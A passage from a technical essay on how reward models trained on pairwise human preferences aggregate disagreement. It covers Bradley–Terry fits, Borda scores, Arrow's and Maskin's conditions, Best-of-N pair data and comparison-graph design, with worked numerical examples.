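This expression is the average share of places that the majority's kind occupies in queries containing both kinds. A pair that contains both kinds has one of each, so for n = 2 the threshold is 50% and a majority always wins. If the policy writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% for three responses and 66% for four. A kind of response that 60% of people like would then lose with four-response queries, because the policy writes it so often that responses of that kind compete with each other.

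Xu and colleagues also tested this on a neural reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In 30% of cases they told it to look for a concise answer, which usually favored GPT-3.5, and otherwise they gave it an instruction that favored GPT-4's fuller answers. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test comparisons. After training on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, its accuracy fell below 50%. The theory predicts this, because the simulated annotators chose GPT-4 responses about 70% of the time, less than their 75% share of the responses. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about how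 often the mechanism harms real datasets, because it used one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately unbalanced queries.

Recording only the favorite from a list and then splitting the record into pairs does not solve the problem. In an idealized version of the four-response design, GPT-3.5 wins 30% of the time, and each win produces three records of it beating GPT-4. GPT-4 wins the other 70%, but each win produces only one record of it beating GPT-3.5. Each list therefore yields an average of 0.9 records favoring GPT-3.5 and 0.7 favoring GPT-4. Complete rankings, like those that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT, would give the correct 70 to 30 split in favor of GPT-4, because each annotator would compare GPT-3.5 with all three other responses.

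Some methods fail even when trained on pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues analyze, scores each response by the logarithm of the policy's own probability for it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response to another, and there are 10 responses of the preferred kind and 100 of the other. The method makes each of the 10 responses 1.5 times as probable as each of the 100, matching the 60 to 40 odds in the comparisons. The 10 together then have a probability of only 15/115, or 13%, because there are more ways to phrase the less popular answer.

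### Comparisons between two other responses

Independence of irrelevant matches applies only when there are at least four responses. If two datasets differ only in their comparisons of C with D, a method that meets the condition must order A and B the same way in both. Arrow's condition also prevents opinions about A versus C from affecting that order, but independence of irrelevant matches allows them to because that comparison involves A.

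When annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win probability, which is the Borda order. Changing only the results of C against D affects neither A's average nor B's, so the fit meets the condition for such changes, although the gap between A's and B's scores can still change.

If some comparisons are missing, the condition conflicts with a principle that most people would accept for sport, that a result against a strong opponent deserves more credit than the same result against a weak one. Chebotarev and Shamis express this as an axiom called self-consistency, because it measures opponents' strength by the method's own scores. Suppose A and B have the same number of comparisons, and we can match each of A's with a different one of B's so that A did at least as well as B, against an opponent with at least as high a score. Then A must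 score at least as high as B, and strictly higher if A did better or faced a higher-scoring opponent in any of the matched comparisons.

Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, proves that no scoring method satisfies both conditions on all datasets. His proof uses four responses and four equally frequent pairs: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. Annotators split evenly on every pair except C–D, where most prefer D.

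- A and C have the same opponents, B and D. They do equally well against B, but A is even with D and C loses to D. Self-consistency puts A above C.
- B and D also have the same opponents, A and C. They do equally well against A, but D beats C and B is only even with C. Self-consistency puts D above B.
- Now suppose B scored at least as high as A. The order would be D, then B, then A, then C, with B and A possibly tied. A's two even results would be against B and D, and B's would be against A and C. Since B would be at least as strong as A, and D stronger than C, A would have earned the same results against stronger opposition. A would have to score above B, which contradicts the supposition.

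So A must score above B. If most annotators prefer C to D instead, then B must score above A, by the same argument with the labels exchanged. Only the result of C against D has changed, and under independence of irrelevant matches that result must not affect the order of A and B.

The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies self-consistency. If 90% of annotators prefer D to C, the fitted order is D, A, B, C, with equal gaps of about 0.44, even though annotators split evenly between A and B. If 90% prefer C to D, the order is C, B, A, D. Self-consistency holds in general because of the balance condition, which requires each response's weighted errors to sum to zero. Suppose A had better results than B against equally strong opponents, yet scored no higher. A's fitted win probabilities would be no higher than B's while its observed ones were higher, so the two sums could not both be zero. The same contradiction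 arises if A's opponents are stronger, because A's fitted win probabilities are then lower.

Not every plausible method has this property. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* finds that many well-known scoring procedures that take account of opponents fail a version of self-consistency. Csató shows that ranking by wins minus losses fails it too, although it meets independence of irrelevant matches. In *Paired comparisons analysis*, González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) judged several ranking methods by a longer list of properties and put Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood among the best.

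The conflict disappears when annotators compare all pairs equally often, because A and B then face the same outside opponents and neither can claim a harder schedule. Ranking by total wins meets both conditions in that case, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order. For one chosen pair of responses, a weaker requirement is enough: A and B must each meet every other response equally often. The balance condition makes A's total wins, weighted by frequency, equal to

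w(A, B) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + Σₖ w(k) × σ(r(A) − r(k)),

where k runs over the other responses and w(k) is the frequency with which each of A and B meets k. B's total is the same expression with A and B exchanged. If A has the higher score, every term in A's total is larger than the matching term in B's, so the order of A and B follows their weighted wins. Comparisons of C with D contribute to neither total, and can change in number as well as result. Csató proves a more general form of this for two other methods, least squares and generalized row sum.

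Csató considers self-consistency harder to dispute than independence of irrelevant matches. In an earlier paper, *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2017), he notes that under the independence condition the performance of a response's opponents does not count. In reward data, different responses usually meet different opponents, so ignoring the opponents' performance would waste much of the information in the comparisons. A team with an incomplete comparison graph therefore has good reason not to require independence of irrelevant matches.

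### Changing only the pair frequencies

The fifth requirement is that changing how often annotators compare each pair must not change the order of A and B, provided the candidates and all the win probabilities stay fixed and the comparisons still connect every response to the others. The Bradley–Terry fit meets this requirement when the win probabilities fit the model or the compared pairs stay on one tree. It fails in the population of 100, where enough extra comparisons of A with B put A first.

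None of the other conditions covers this failure. Arrow's condition does not apply because nobody's ranking has changed, and candidate-removal independence does not apply because C is still a candidate. Independence of irrelevant matches does not apply to three responses, since every pair contains A or B.

A poor choice of pairs can make the fitted reward contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a third of annotators rank four responses D, C, A, B, another third rank them C, A, B, D, and the rest rank them A, B, D, C. Everyone prefers A to B, but two thirds prefer C to A, two thirds prefer D to C, and two thirds prefer B to D. If the team compares only those last three pairs, the fitted score rises by log 2 from A to C, from C to D, and from D to B, so B scores 2.08 above A. The fitted reward then predicts that B beats A 89% of the time, although no annotator prefers B to A. If the team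 compares all six pairs equally often, A scores highest.

A method can avoid this dependence if annotators have compared every pair. For example, a team could estimate each pair's win probability separately and then average the estimates with weights fixed in advance. Extra comparisons of one pair would make its estimate more precise without giving it more influence. If some pairs have no comparisons, any method has to rely on an assumption about them.

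### The price of Arrow's condition

Arrow's theorem shows that his condition is much harder to satisfy. With three or more options, no rule can meet all four of these demands, as Maskin states them: it produces a ranking for every possible collection of individual rankings, it puts A above B if everyone prefers A to B, it does not let any one person always get their way, and it meets the independence condition. Majority voting on each pair meets the independence condition, but it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. A fitted reward always gives a ranking, because scores are numbers. When all pairs are compared equally often, it also respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must fail the independence condition. In the four-response example, the fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference. Arrow's theorem does not make this unavoidable, because a better choice of pairs would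 have prevented it.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to annotators who train a language model. He concludes that any voting rule that meets Arrow's other conditions would give all the power to one annotator, and that developers should therefore disclose the rule they use, for instance in a model card. The recommendation is sound, but for a fitted reward, developers also have to disclose how often each pair was compared. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading the theorem as proof that democratic input is unworkable, since which axioms are desirable depends on the decision being made.

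One way around the theorem is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible collection of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on combining benchmark results, describes this approach and cites a 1966 theorem by Amartya Sen that gives a sufficient condition for majority voting to produce a consistent ranking. The population of 100 meets this condition because nobody ranks C first. Majority voting puts A first, B second and C last, both before and after the 40 annotators move C. But a reward model must score responses to thousands of prompts, and a team cannot assume that opinions meet a condition like Sen's on all of them.

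### Evidence of how strongly people prefer B

Maskin rejects Arrow's condition as too strict, arguing that the position of a third option carries information about the strength of a preference. His weaker version requires the collective order of A and B to stay the same only if every person keeps A and B in the same order, with the same number of options ranked between them.

The argument requires that an observer cannot tell the three options apart in advance, so that any assignment of the same three utilities to them is equally likely. If a person ranks the options B, C, A, the gap between B and A is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. If the person ranks them B, A, C, it is only the difference between the highest and middle ones. The expected gap is therefore larger when C lies between B and A. For example, if utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1,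 the expected gap is 1/2 with C in between and 1/4 otherwise.

With these numbers, the reversal in the population of 100 has a reasonable interpretation. Of the 55 annotators who prefer A, 45 place A and B next to each other and 10 put C between them, for a total expected gap of 16.25 in A's favor. Of the 45 who prefer B, 40 put C in between, and the total for all 45 is 21.25. B leads because its supporters seem to have stronger preferences. Once those 40 move C to the bottom, the total for B drops to 11.25 and A leads. Under Maskin's condition, C's position is relevant evidence of how strongly annotators prefer A or B.

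Maskin proves that, for a continuum of voters, only Borda's rule satisfies this condition along with several weak ones, such as treating all voters and all options alike. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits the effect of a small change in preferences. The supporting conditions matter, since Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs sensible rules for three candidates that meet Maskin's condition but are far from Borda. With more than three candidates, the conditions allow fewer alternatives to Borda, and *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) derives Borda's rule for finite electorates too.

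The defense does not cover removing candidates. Maskin says his condition rules out spoilers, but he means candidates who change the result by taking first places from a rival. He treats an absent candidate as one everybody ranks last. Under the 100 annotators' actual rankings, B leads A, although nobody ranks C first. If they all ranked C last, A would lead B. A team that expects to drop weak candidates later therefore cannot rely on Maskin's condition to keep the rest in the same order.

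The defense also doesn't cover a data collector's choice of which pairs to compare, which may depend on a budget or a sampling script. In Maskin's setting, every voter ranks every option, and where voters place C indicates the strength of a preference. In reward modelling, C's influence also depends on how many comparisons include it. Moving from equal frequencies to a plan that assigns 80% of comparisons to A–B puts A first, even though the 100 rankings, and any evidence of intensity in them, are the same under both plans.

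Unequal opponent frequencies can violate Maskin's own condition. Suppose a team draws both responses in each comparison independently, with probabilities of 25% for A, 25% for B, 10% for C and 40% for D. The fitted rewards then rank the responses by Borda score, here the average win rate against opponents drawn with those probabilities. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank B immediately above A, and the other 40 rank the responses A, C, B, D. B comes out slightly ahead of A. If those 40 swap C and D, they still prefer A to B with exactly one response in between, so Maskin's condition requires B to stay ahead. But A now leads, because the response between A and B is now D, a more frequent opponent than C.

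His assumption that the options are interchangeable in advance is also doubtful for many candidate sets. If C is a response that a team deliberately broke to make easy pairs, nearly everyone will rank it last, so its position will give little information about the gap between A and B. If C is a light paraphrase of A, the ranking A, C, B gives hardly more evidence of A's lead over B than the ranking A, B.

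A team can still defend unequal comparison frequencies if it has a reason for them. For example, if it samples opponents from the policy it intends to improve, a response's Borda score is the probability that an annotator prefers that response to one sampled from the policy. This probability is meaningful even though it changes with the policy. The team would then require independence only from accidental frequencies, and it would have to show that its comparisons follow the distribution it chose.

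## Choosing the responses to be compared

Teams rarely decide directly how often each response appears as an opponent. If they sample both responses in each comparison from a language model, the opponent distribution is set by how often the model writes each response. In the population of 100, whether A or B comes first then depends on how often the model writes C, because B overtakes A once C is common enough.

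The crossing point is easy to calculate when the team draws both responses independently. Let m be the amount by which A's win probability against B exceeds 50%, let g be B's advantage against C, which is p(B, C) − p(A, C), and let c be C's share of the draws. A's Borda score then exceeds B's by

(1 − c) × m − c × g,

so B overtakes A once c exceeds m / (m + g). In the population of 100, m is 0.05 and g is 0.30, which gives one seventh. A newer version of the model, a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes output more varied) or a filter on length could move c past that point, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

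### When a few percent reverse the order

The crossing point is much lower in the example from Shirali and colleagues in which the ranking reverses when a third response's share rises from 2% to 4%. Half the users have one set of scores for responses X, Y and Z, the other half have another, and each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Score for first half | Score for second half | Average score |
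|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Applying the logistic function to each half's score differences and averaging gives the win probabilities.

| Pair | First half | Second half | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| X over Z | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| Y over Z | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

Y narrowly beats X (m = 0.0021). X does better than Y against Z (g = 0.0545), because users who dislike X choose it over Z about a quarter of the time, while those who dislike Y almost never choose it over Z. The crossing point is therefore 0.0021 / 0.0566, or about 3.7%.

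This reversal has very little practical effect. Y leads by about 0.004 when Z's share is 2%, and X leads by about 0.0006 when it is 4%. With β at 0.1, training would shift the policy's odds between X and Y by a factor of only 1.04 in the first case and 1.006 in the second. A team would need over 200,000 direct comparisons to tell a 49.8% win probability from an even split. Larger changes in the mix have a noticeable effect. If all three responses are equally common, X leads by 0.07, which roughly doubles its odds against Y in the policy.

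In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, a response that nobody ranks first has a much larger effect. X and Y keep their scores, and both halves of the population give Z a score of 2. With only X and Y in the candidate set, Y leads by 0.008. When Z is added and all three are equally common, the Borda scores are 0.62 for X and 0.55 for Y, and X leads by 0.32 in the fitted reward. With β at 0.1, that lead multiplies X's odds against Y by about 24. Less than 1% of the draws would be enough for Z to reverse the order, although the average score still favors Y.

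The crossing point also depends on how consistently people answer. Shirali and colleagues halve every score difference in the original example, which makes users' choices noisier, and find that Y comes first even when all three responses are equally common. The crossing point moves from 3.7% to 93%, because noise greatly increases Y's margin over X and nearly eliminates X's advantage against Z. A team therefore needs the win probabilities its own annotators produce, not just people's underlying scores, to work out the safe range for a candidate mix.

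### How often survey questions show the effect

The Pew question about electric vehicles gives some idea of whether real disagreement can have this effect. Of the participants, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic and 7% gave no leaning. When all answers were equally common as opponents, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice in each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward across participants. The opponent distribution that changed the top answer was at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the even one, so a fifth of the probability had moved between answers.

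Shirali and colleagues observed only the share of each group that chose each answer. They assumed that choices within a group satisfy Luce's condition, which makes an answer's reward the logarithm of its share, and calculated every pairwise win probability from those rewards. If 30% of a group chose one answer and 15% chose another, the more popular answer is calculated to win two thirds of comparisons, although no participant compared the two. The assumption is doubtful for answers on a scale, since someone who says "very likely" would presumably pick "somewhat likely" over "not at all likely" almost every time, whatever the overall shares. The survey also asked people to predict their own behavior rather than judge responses.

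Shirali and colleagues applied the same method to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys to estimate roughly how often such reversals are possible. For each question, they searched for the smallest change to an even opponent distribution that would reverse the order of any two answers while keeping every answer in the mix. Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 questions some change altered the top answer. For half of the 306, the smallest change had a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from the even distribution.

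These counts are worst cases, because the search looked for the most damaging mix of answers. For the other 80% of questions, no mix of the same answers would have changed the order under the model. Shirali and colleagues suggest that political groups often answered similarly, so a single reward would have described them well. But their calculation gives everyone in a group the same rewards, so it would miss disagreements within a group.

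### Adding a color to a training run

Survey calculations stop at the Borda score, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also tests the effect in a trained language model. The experiment simulates a population in which 40% rank red first, green second and blue last, while 60% rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue therefore beats each of the other colors in 60% of comparisons, and red always beats green. The average win probability against the other two colors is 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green.

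The researchers built a dataset of 2,048 comparisons. For each one, they drew two different colors at random, drew a person from the population and recorded which color that person preferred. They then fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, as a reward model, and used it to train another copy with reinforcement learning. A second dataset of the same size contained only red and blue, with the same three fifths preferring blue.

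When the dataset contained only red and blue, the trained policy almost never answered red. When it also contained green, the policy answered red almost every time. The theory predicts this reversal, since with unlimited data blue's reward exceeds red's by log(1.5), or 0.41, in the two-color case, and red's exceeds blue's by 0.30 in the three-color case. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the results, because each pair received about 680 comparisons, enough to estimate a 60% win probability to within four percentage points. A maximal lottery is a voting rule that chooses at random among options when no option beats all the others. A policy trained to approximate one answered blue in both cases.

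The policy's near-certainty has a separate cause, which is that the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the reference policy to zero. Without that penalty, even a small lead in reward gave one color nearly all the probability. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, a lead of 0.30 would multiply red's odds against blue by only about 1.4.

The two runs also differed in their prompts, which listed only the colors available in that run. A stricter test would keep the three-color prompt and vary only the comparisons. It could also vary green's share of the draws. With m at 0.1 and g at 0.4, the crossing point is 20%, and below that share blue should come first even with green in the dataset.

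The researchers know the population's true preferences in a synthetic test like this, so it can show that the reversal still occurs with a neural reward model and an imperfect training algorithm. It doesn't measure how often the reversal happens in practice, because the researchers chose the rankings to produce it, and three one-word answers give a reward model little opportunity to generalize between similar texts.

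### The reward learned from Best-of-N pairs

Many teams sample more than two responses per prompt. In Best-of-N data, a judge picks the best of N responses as the chosen one, and the team pairs it with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyzes what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs. The analysis assumes a single underlying reward with no ties and a judge who always picks the best response.

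The calculation is simplest if the team draws the rejected response separately from the same generator. The generator produces response y with probability b(y), y or something worse with probability F(y), and something worse than y with probability F⁻(y). All N draws are y or worse with probability F(y)ᴺ, and all are worse than y with probability F⁻(y)ᴺ. The best draw is therefore y with probability F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

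The chosen and rejected responses are independent, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and the score of y is the logarithm of its probability as a chosen response divided by its probability as a rejected one:

r(y) = log( [F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ] / b(y) ).

Since b(y) equals F(y) − F⁻(y), the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to

F(y)ᴺ⁻¹ + F(y)ᴺ⁻² × F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ᴺ⁻¹.

A better response has a higher F and F⁻, and therefore a higher score, so the fit preserves the judge's order for any N. For N = 2, the expression is F(y) + F⁻(y), which is twice the response's Borda score against the generator's output.

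The size of the gaps is another matter. The table gives the scores of four equally likely responses, with the worst fixed at 0.

| Response | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.95 | 5.16 | 10.98 |
| Second | 1.61 | 4.17 | 8.75 |
| Third | 1.10 | 2.71 | 5.54 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between best and worst grows from 1.95 to about 11, although the judge prefers the best response every time in both cases. The formula doesn't account for how much better that response is. The scores would be the same if the four responses were nearly equal in quality, or if the worst were dangerous. The gaps reflect each response's position in the generator's output, and they widen as N grows.

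A trained policy depends on those reward gaps divided by the penalty β, so raising N from 2 to 8 at fixed β has much the same effect as cutting β by a factor of five to seven. A team that changes N should therefore retune β before attributing a change in the policy to better data.

The generator can also widen the gaps. With three responses and N = 4, if the middle response makes up 10% of the output and the other two split the rest, the best response scores 3.1 above the worst. If the middle response makes up 80%, the gap is 8.1. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* calls the probability lying between two responses in the reward order their "between mass", and shows that the gap between them grows by about log(F(y)/F(y′)) for each unit increase in N. Between mass alone doesn't determine this growth, because the logarithm depends on the ratio of the two positions. In the four-response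 table, neighboring responses are all equally far apart in the generator's output, but at N = 8 the two worst differ by 5.5 and the two best by 2.2. The data therefore separates poor responses from each other more than it separates good ones.

### When the judges disagree

With a single consistent judge, N never affects the order, but with a mixed population it can. Suppose the generator writes A, B and C equally often, a different member of the population of 100 picks the best of each set of N, and the team draws the rejected response separately. Each annotator picks their favorite with probability 1 − (2/3)ᴺ, their second choice with probability (2/3)ᴺ − (1/3)ᴺ, and their last choice with probability (1/3)ᴺ. Averaging over the 100 annotators gives each response's probability of being chosen.

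| N | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.7% | 41.1% | B |
| 3 | 41.5% | 43.7% | B |
| 4 | 45.6% | 44.6% | A |
| 8 | 53.1% | 45.0% | A |

With small sets, B benefits from being a common second choice, because many sets don't contain A. With large sets, nearly every set contains all three responses, and A wins because 55 of the 100 annotators rank it first. A team that moved from N = 2 to N = 4 to get cleaner labels would reverse the learned order of A and B. A test of how well the Bradley–Terry model fits would not detect this reversal, because the independent draw makes the fit exact for every N.

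### When both responses come from the same set

Teams usually take the rejected response from the same set of N. Best-vs-Random picks it at random from the remaining N − 1 candidates, and Best-vs-Worst picks the lowest-ranked candidate. Either way, the chosen response always outranks the rejected one, so every recorded win probability is 0 or 1. The formula no longer applies, because widening the reward gap between any two compared responses always lowers the loss.

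Separate draws avoid this because they sometimes pair a set of poor candidates with a good rejected response. With four responses and N = 2, the worst response is recorded as beating the best in one of every eight comparisons between them. These comparisons contradict the judge's order, but they keep the gap at log 7. In the practical variants, the gaps depend instead on what limits the reward model, such as its architecture, a penalty on large scores or stopping training early.

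Pair frequencies matter again under such limits, since a model that can't widen every score gap will widen those that lower the loss most. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves that for a convex family of reward models with bounded scores, the Best-vs-Random fit approaches the separate-draw fit as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two fits' score gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1). Best-vs-Worst converges exponentially fast to its own counterpart, in which the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N.

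The theorem averages those differences over the pairs in the training data, and some pairs become very rare when N is large. The average difference can therefore be small even when the differences are large on pairs that annotators seldom see. The theorem also keeps the bound on scores fixed, but the gaps in the formula grow roughly in proportion to N and eventually exceed any fixed bound.

### Wider gaps, fewer kinds of comparison

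A wide gap between two responses helps when data is limited, because a sampling error must exceed the gap to reverse their order. But as N rises, the best response wins most sets and appears in most pairs. In the four-response example with separate draws, 62.5% of comparisons include the best response at N = 2, and 93% do at N = 8. The share comparing the two worst responses falls from one in 12 to one in 768, so a team with 1,000 comparisons at N = 8 would expect about one between those two.

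The order of the other responses then depends mostly on how often each beats the best one. At N = 8, the third-best response wins about one in 232 of those comparisons and the worst wins one in 58,976, so the fit depends on very rare events. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* describes this as a loss of connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in a test. With separate draws, the loss is limited because every response is still regularly compared with the best one. If the rejected response is instead the worst of its set, almost all comparisons at large N are between the best response and the worst.

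The synthetic experiment used 16 items and a known reward, with separate draws and a test that weighted every pair equally. With few comparisons, larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 comparisons upward, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. The theory predicts this trade-off, and the experiment's conditions were chosen to match the theory.

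A more realistic experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset, and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, acted as the judge and also labeled the test pairs. Again, larger N helped most when pairs were scarce. N = 16 with 2,048 pairs matched the accuracy of N = 2 with 8,192 pairs, but required 32,768 generated responses instead of 16,384. Best-vs-Worst beat Best-vs-Random with few pairs and performed about the same with many. Small N never overtook large N, perhaps because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses.

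The researchers conclude that teams should choose a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are cheap, but that advice depends on what counts as a label. They estimate that a knockout tournament finds the best of N candidates in at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up. That is the number of rounds, and the tournament actually takes N − 1 comparisons. If annotators judge two responses at a time, 2,048 sets of 16 require 30,720 judgments, nearly four times the 8,192 that the N = 2 design needs for the same accuracy. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best candidate at a glance, as they might with images, or if the team also trains on the other judgments from the tournament.

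### Reshaping what the generator produces

A team can also change the generator's output before forming the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* tests this on three datasets by making responses in a chosen band of judge scores, covering 30% of the score distribution, either more or less common. It then builds 512 Best-vs-Random pairs with N = 4, trains a reward model, and averages its accuracy over ten runs.

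On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, adding low-scoring responses produced the clearest improvement. Adding high-scoring responses or removing low-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. The important test comparisons in this dataset are between harmful and acceptable responses, and a generator that writes mostly excellent answers produces few comparisons of that kind.

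For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, each test pair consisted of a correct solution and the incorrect solution that the judge scored highest. Removing responses from the middle of the generator's distribution raised accuracy, and adding responses near the top lowered it. The result for the middle fits the between-mass principle because the generator's responses clustered around a score of 25. Correct solutions in the test averaged about 25 and incorrect ones about 15, so the middle of the generator's output was at the upper end of the range between them. On UltraFeedback, adding responses in the middle and upper bands generally lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it.

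These results support matching the generator to the intended use, but they are weaker evidence for the exact principle. The explanation for each dataset depends on where its test scores fall, and a team would have to know where they fall before it could predict which band to add. The GSM8K test kept only pairs in which the judge scored the correct solution at least two points higher, so it measured agreement with the judge on problems that the judge got right. None of the experiments included people who disagree with one another, so they can't show whether reshaping the output would change which response a divided population appears to prefer.

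### Decisions to make before generating candidates

A team should first decide which alternatives a response ought to beat. If it chooses the output of the policy it will train, it should record the model version and sampling settings that produced it. If the reward has to serve several policies, the team can fix a mixture of their outputs and draw both responses in each pair independently from that mixture. The fitted reward then ranks responses by a Borda score with known weights. When a new model version replaces the old one, the team has to decide whether the earlier comparisons still represent the alternatives it cares about.

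A small pilot can show whether the mix is likely to matter. Suppose two styles of answer compete closely, and a third is common in one generator's output but rare in another's. Estimating the three win probabilities gives m and g, and therefore the crossing point, the share at which the order of the first two styles reverses. If the planned share is far from that point, moderate changes to the generator will not affect their order. If the pilot doesn't show which of the two wins the direct comparison, it can't locate the crossing point either, and the team should treat the order as unsettled rather than accept whichever order the generator's mix produces.

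The team should then fix N, the rule for picking the rejected response, and who picks the best candidate. It should budget for all the judgments this requires, not just the pairs it yields, and keep every candidate, including those that never enter a pair. If different people pick the best response for different sets, a pilot at two values of N would show whether the order of the leading responses depends on N. The team also needs to know which distinctions the reward must make in use, such as harmful from acceptable or correct from nearly correct. Before paying for any labels, it should check that the generator produces enough responses on both sides of each distinction.

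## Laying out the comparison graph

Once a team has its candidate responses, it must decide which pairs annotators will judge and how many judgments each pair will get. Ten responses form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so teams with large candidate sets usually leave most pairs out. The choice of pairs and the number of judgments for each determine whether finite scores exist and how precisely the team can estimate the differences between them. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the population, these choices also affect which scores the estimates approach as the data grow.

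### When finite scores exist

Ford's 1957 theorem guarantees finite scores only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A connected comparison graph can fail this condition. The easiest way to check it is to draw an arrow from winner to loser for every recorded judgment and see whether the arrows lead, directly or through other responses, from every response to every other.

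Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, C in 10 of 10 and D in 5 of 5, and annotators compare no other pairs. The graph is connected, but C and D never win. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what an unpenalized fit implies in such cases. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Arrows run both ways between A and B, so A has a fitted probability of 60% against B. Paths lead from A and B to C and D but not back, so A and B each have a fitted probability of 100% against C and D. No path leads from C to D or from D to C, so the data are compatible with any probability between them. On data like these, a fitting program often runs until it reaches its iteration limit.

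Regularization, such as a penalty on large scores, makes the scores finite. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss gives 1.71 for A, 1.20 for B, −1.24 for D and −1.66 for C. The fit now predicts that D beats C 60% of the time, although nobody compared them and both lost every comparison. D ranks higher only because annotators compared it with A half as often as they compared C with A. With a penalty ten times weaker, the gap between A and C grows from 3.4 to 5.2, and D still leads C by 0.49. The penalty therefore determines the size of some gaps, and together with the pair frequencies it determines the order of C and D.

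Of the 1,399 sets of CoVal rankings that Holliday and colleagues checked, all but 79 avoid this problem, because with about 17 people ranking only four responses, there are many chances for someone to rank a less popular response above a more popular one. Each of the 79 has a group of responses that nobody ranked below any response outside the group. For example, if everyone puts the same response last, the other three form such a group.

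Reward datasets usually have far fewer comparisons per prompt. A single comparison on a prompt always fails the condition, and so does a ranking by one annotator, because the lowest-ranked response never wins. Whether the scores stay finite then depends on penalties, early stopping and what the network has learned from other prompts.

### Sampling error as electrical resistance

When finite scores exist, an analogy with electrical circuits shows how precisely a layout measures each gap. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat every compared pair as a conductor. If annotators compare i and j n times and the win probability is p, its conductance is

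n × p × (1 − p).

The effective resistance between two responses is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. With enough data, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this resistance equals the variance of the estimated gap between their scores, so its square root is the standard error.

The variances of estimated reward gaps combine like resistances in a circuit. Along a chain of comparisons, the gap between the two end responses is the sum of independently estimated gaps, so the variances add, as resistances do in series. If two separate paths join the same two responses, each gives an independent estimate of the same gap, and the precisions (inverse variances) add, as conductances do in parallel.

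Take ten responses, 900 comparisons and nearly even preferences, so that p × (1 − p) is about 1/4.

- In a complete graph, annotators compare each of the 45 pairs 20 times, and each pair has a conductance of 5. The effective resistance between any two of n equally connected responses is 2 divided by n times the conductance, here 2/50, or 0.04. The standard error of every gap is 0.2.
- In a star, annotators compare one central response with each of the other nine 100 times. Each pair has a conductance of 25 and a resistance of 0.04. Two outer responses are two steps apart, so their resistance is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.28.
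- In a chain, annotators compare each response with the next 100 times. The ends are nine steps apart, so their resistance is 0.36 and the standard error is 0.6.

A gap of two standard errors corresponds to a 60% preference in the complete graph and a 77% preference between the ends of the chain. Measuring the gap between the ends of the chain as precisely as in the complete graph would take nine times as many comparisons, or 8,100.

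The standard error for a directly compared pair is 0.2 in all three layouts. In any connected graph, multiplying each compared pair's conductance by its effective resistance and adding up the results gives the number of responses minus one, which here is 9. The total conductance is always 225, so the variance for compared pairs averages 9/225, or 0.04, whatever the layout. Rearranging the comparisons cannot lower this average, but it can change how well the data measure the pairs that annotators never saw.

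The ranking of layouts changes if the responses differ widely in quality. A pair with a 95% win probability has about a fifth of the conductance of an even one, because most of its results are predictable. Suppose the true scores of the ten responses are spaced one point apart, the chain links neighbors in order of quality, and the star has a middling response at its center.

| Layout | Largest standard error, even preferences | Standard error between best and worst, scores one point apart |
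|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Star | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| Chain | 0.60 | 0.68 |

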